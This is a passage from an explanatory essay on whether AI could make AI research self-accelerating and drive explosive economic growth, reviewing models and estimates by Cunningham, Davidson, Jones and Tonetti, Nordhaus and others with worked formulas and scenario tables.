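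A reasonable reply is that companies looked for algorithms that would work well on more chips because they expected to have more every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how productive that search would be, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

### How much research productivity AI would have to add

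A different approach is to ask whether each improvement in AI now speeds up research enough to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r · u · 6.5 > 1

where u is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point on the index. The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. A 1% rise in computing power adds about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms does the same.

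They take r to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. To meet the condition, u must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a model one point better than the last would raise research productivity by 15%, which would eventually make algorithms 15% more efficient, enough to add the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value of u from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of a benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

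Whether the condition holds depends on r. If r is 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/(6.5 × 1.5), or about 10%, and 9% is just below it. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold is about 8%, so 9% meets the condition.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | Smallest r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
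| 12-fold | 15% | 1.0 |

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. Research also needs chips, so it speeds up by less than its staff do. If staff account for a third of research costs, and each input's share of costs reflects how much it matters, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. Research effort would then rise 3% per point, and r would have to be above 5.

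On the other hand, averaging over 16 points understates the current rate if AI's usefulness to researchers has grown faster recently than it did at first, as it probably has. Suppose productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points, then reached four times its starting level over the last six. The average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be about 16% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak but getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

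### What AI companies' figures reveal

Other figures from AI companies show how much AI contributes to research but provide little evidence about r. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Code is an input to research, and eight times as much code may not produce eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic also compared its models' choices of what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is taking on some of the judgement involved in research as well as the routine work, but the comparison doesn't measure how far each good decision advances the field.

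OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour is adding this quickly to research input, the assumption that input triples each year is out of date. If input now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the simple ratio would put r at 0.68 instead of 1. That would probably be too low, because progress takes time to catch up when research input suddenly grows faster. Stockfish's ratio was too high for the opposite reason. A better estimate would need figures for the computing power behind models trained since 2024 and for companies' research spending on people, experiments and AI labour. Companies haven't published most of these figures.

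## Simulations and forecasts for the whole economy

How fast the economy grows depends on both the returns to research and how much work AI can do outside research. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

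### Davidson's odds

World economic growth has sped up enormously over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150, which makes growth of 30% a year look absurd. Davidson explained both facts with one feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. When families in richer countries began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people, so growth stopped accelerating. AI that could do human work would restore the loop, because extra output could buy extra AI workers.

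The historical record can be read in other ways. Growth may have jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, from one fairly constant rate to another, in which case there was never an accelerating trend for AI to restore. The estimates of ancient output are also so rough that the shape of the curve may depend heavily on guesswork. And a curve fitted to all 10,000 years fits recent decades poorly, because growth did not keep accelerating as the curve implies. Davidson therefore relied on growth models as well as history. In many of these models, growth explodes once machines can replace workers.

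Davidson answered several objections. Two centuries of automation haven't raised the growth rate because people were still doing essential work, which left the feedback loop incomplete. Full automation can outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth of 30% a year can't continue forever, but twenty years of it would multiply output 190-fold. Bottlenecks were harder to dismiss, because growth might stay far below 30% if AI couldn't do a few essential tasks or if some experiments couldn't be sped up.

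In a summary of the report, Davidson put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. This combined a chance of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a chance of over one in three that explosive growth would follow. The chance of human-level AI arriving early enough would surely be higher today. If it were 90% and the other stayed at one in three, the overall probability would be 30%. Davidson also gave at least a 25% chance to a slowdown in which the world economy grows 1.4% a year, doubling in about 50 years.

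Two years later, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments. They used nearly the same threshold, but compared each year's output with the previous peak so that a rebound from a disaster wouldn't count as explosive growth. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because the prediction requires applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

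### A singularity within six years

The feedback condition of Davidson and colleagues turns this general worry into sums. With their estimates of the returns to research, growth leads to a Type II singularity if

1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A + f_Y > 1

where each f is again the share of tasks that AI does in software research (S), hardware research (H), all other research (A) and production (Y). The 0.53 is what you get by dividing returns of 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy, by a labour share of 60%.

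If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the left-hand side is 7.53 times that share, so about 13% is enough to cross the threshold of 1. Automating all software research and nothing else gives exactly 1, while automating all general research alone gives only 0.53. Automating a little over 20% of hardware research would be enough by itself, because that share is multiplied by 5.

The returns to chip research itself may be much lower than 5, because chipmakers relied on advances in other fields. With returns of 1 instead, the share needed everywhere rises from 13% to about 28%.

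| What AI does | Sum | Sum with 1 in place of 5 | Simulated time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 1.13 | 6 years |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | 0.71 | 9 years |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | 0.53 | 16 years |
| All software research only | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| All general research only | 0.53 | 0.53 | none |

The six-year run is faster than the nine-year run even though its feedback is weaker overall. This is probably because the time to a singularity depends on the starting growth rate as well as the strength of the feedback, and AI software already improves much faster than anything else in the economy.

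The software-led case still produces a singularity with a lower estimate for chips, unlike the other two dated cases. It also does so if the estimate for software is lowered from 1 to the chess engine's 0.83 while the estimate for chips stays at 5, which gives a sum of 1.16. With both lower estimates, the sum falls to 0.96 and there is no singularity.

All three dates come from runs without bottlenecks. These runs assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, that the returns to research stay the same as technology advances, and that any number of AI researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation may spread fast enough to overcome bottlenecks, but this doesn't support the six-year date, because bottlenecks could delay a singularity for a long time without preventing it.

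### Weak links in goods and ideas

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, in the production of both ideas and goods.

They first worked out how much automation has contributed to growth. The share of tasks that machines do isn't in any official statistics, so they had a ChatGPT research tool list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

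Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The main benefit of automating a task is therefore that its productivity starts to grow at the machines' pace. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken on another task, at least 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall productivity.

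Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people would be only 0.1 points.

Their model has a striking consequence for very cheap software. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

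(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the economy about 2% richer, and with σ at 0.3 less than 1% richer. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise output by 19% with σ at 0.3. The gain would be 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75, so a modest error in σ makes a big difference.

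The history of computers supports a low value. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing rapidly. Prices fell faster than use grew, as they do when something else is the bottleneck.

But these are one-off gains from today's tasks. The calculation leaves out any new ideas the extra cognitive work would produce, which are the whole reason to expect a singularity. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes them. In that model, part of the economy's output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

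### Two futures for automation

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, and Jones presented newer numbers for both in May 2026, in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to about 2.6% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 15% higher than they would be with steady 2% growth. In the second, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always be left to people, so growth would pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth before then. These numbers are far from settled, and the version from late March had growth of 9.6% in 2040.

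Jones and Tonetti condense the difference into a number they call Φ (phi), which has the same job as the sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Roughly,

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the yearly rate at which people get better at their own tasks, and 3% is the initial growth of total output.

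At the historical x of 1.7%, Φ is just under 1. At the computer industry's 4%, it is about 2. The formula puts the threshold at x = 1.75%, which is so close to the historical figure that estimates based on ChatGPT's judgements are too imprecise to tell the two apart. Even below the threshold, growth can eventually become fast. With the more exact Φ of 0.95, it settles at 19% a year, though it takes more than a century to reach that rate.

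So Jones and Tonetti don't reject a singularity, and Jones's summary is that growth could explode "but slowly". Their "Moore's Law Everywhere" economy has a higher Φ than the sum in any of Davidson and colleagues' dated runs. Yet in the March version it took about 40 years to explode, because the tasks still done by people slowed growth until machines had taken over nearly all of them.

Jones's broader case for patience comes from history. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all transformed working life, and some of them also made research easier, yet US growth stayed near 2%. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from falling, and that AI may do the same for a while longer. Jones also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

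The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay reads it more cautiously. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, the editor argues that AI's effect on growth will stay modest for at least a decade or two because of limits outside AI, such as land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change. This is a reasonable summary of the first scenario, but growth of 13% by 2040 is not modest.

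### How fast can machines take over the remaining tasks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to these weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor blog, 2026) argues that the elasticity matters only while people are the bottleneck, so the disagreement is mainly about how soon they will stop being one.

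Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient through the night, for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would still limit growth after that, but human labour mostly wouldn't. On this view, the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effects of AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another.

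The model's formula supports part of this criticism, because Φ depends on x. If the human share of tasks falls by 1.7% a year, it halves in about 40 years, compared with about 17 years at 4%. Tadepalli's estimates for AI research imply that machines are taking over more than half of the remaining human tasks every year. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, whereas the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

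These rates describe different kinds of work. Tadepalli's covers computer tasks whose results are fairly easy to check, while Jones and Tonetti's also covers work such as wiring and nursing. A rate seen in software engineering could apply to AI research long before it applied to construction. The forecast of robots by 2030 depends on it spreading to physical work almost at once, and progress on computer tasks is weak evidence for that. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race across the desert.

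Forecasters mostly expect AI to raise growth far less than a singularity would. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of about 1.7%. Even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4%. The respondents presumably know that AI can improve quickly, so their answers reflect doubts about how quickly the economy would respond.

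### Looking for a take-off in the data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus checked economic data for signs of an approaching singularity. Nordhaus reasoned that if information technology could replace other inputs easily enough to cause one, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be rising, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

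Jones and Tonetti's data on related measures are mixed. Capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as it should before a take-off. But the share of income that goes to computers has been falling, which is evidence against a take-off driven by computing, since that should make computers more important to the economy.

Building data centres raises GDP even if the computers inside them turn out to be useless, so GDP growth from a construction boom is little evidence that AI is accelerating research. The boom does, however, supply the chips that the feedback loops need.

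Productivity gains might stay small for some time even if AI keeps improving quickly, because organisations change slowly, which Conversable Economist lists among the limits on growth. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to change its procedures, training and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Such delays could keep Jones and Tonetti's x near its historical value however capable AI became.

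The argument is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the models also use them, face few outside rules, and stand to gain a great deal from adopting them early.

A take-off that began in research could be well under way before it appeared in GDP. National statisticians value most of companies' in-house research at what it costs. If a laboratory's AI researchers became ten times as productive on the same budget, GDP wouldn't change until customers bought something new that resulted from their work. Even then, weak links could hide the improvement for a while, as they did when computers became vastly more powerful but earned a smaller share of income.

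Once automated research began to affect GDP, its effect could grow faster than statisticians could confirm it. If it added 0.25 percentage points to growth in the first year, and that addition doubled every year, the effect would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary business cycle for two or three years. By the sixth year, it would add 8 percentage points.

Steady growth today is good evidence that explosive growth hasn't started, but weak evidence about whether it will. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, two economies follow almost the same path for the next 75 years, even though one is heading for infinite income and the other's growth will eventually fall to 0.5%. They differ only in whether machines can ever do the last 3% of tasks.
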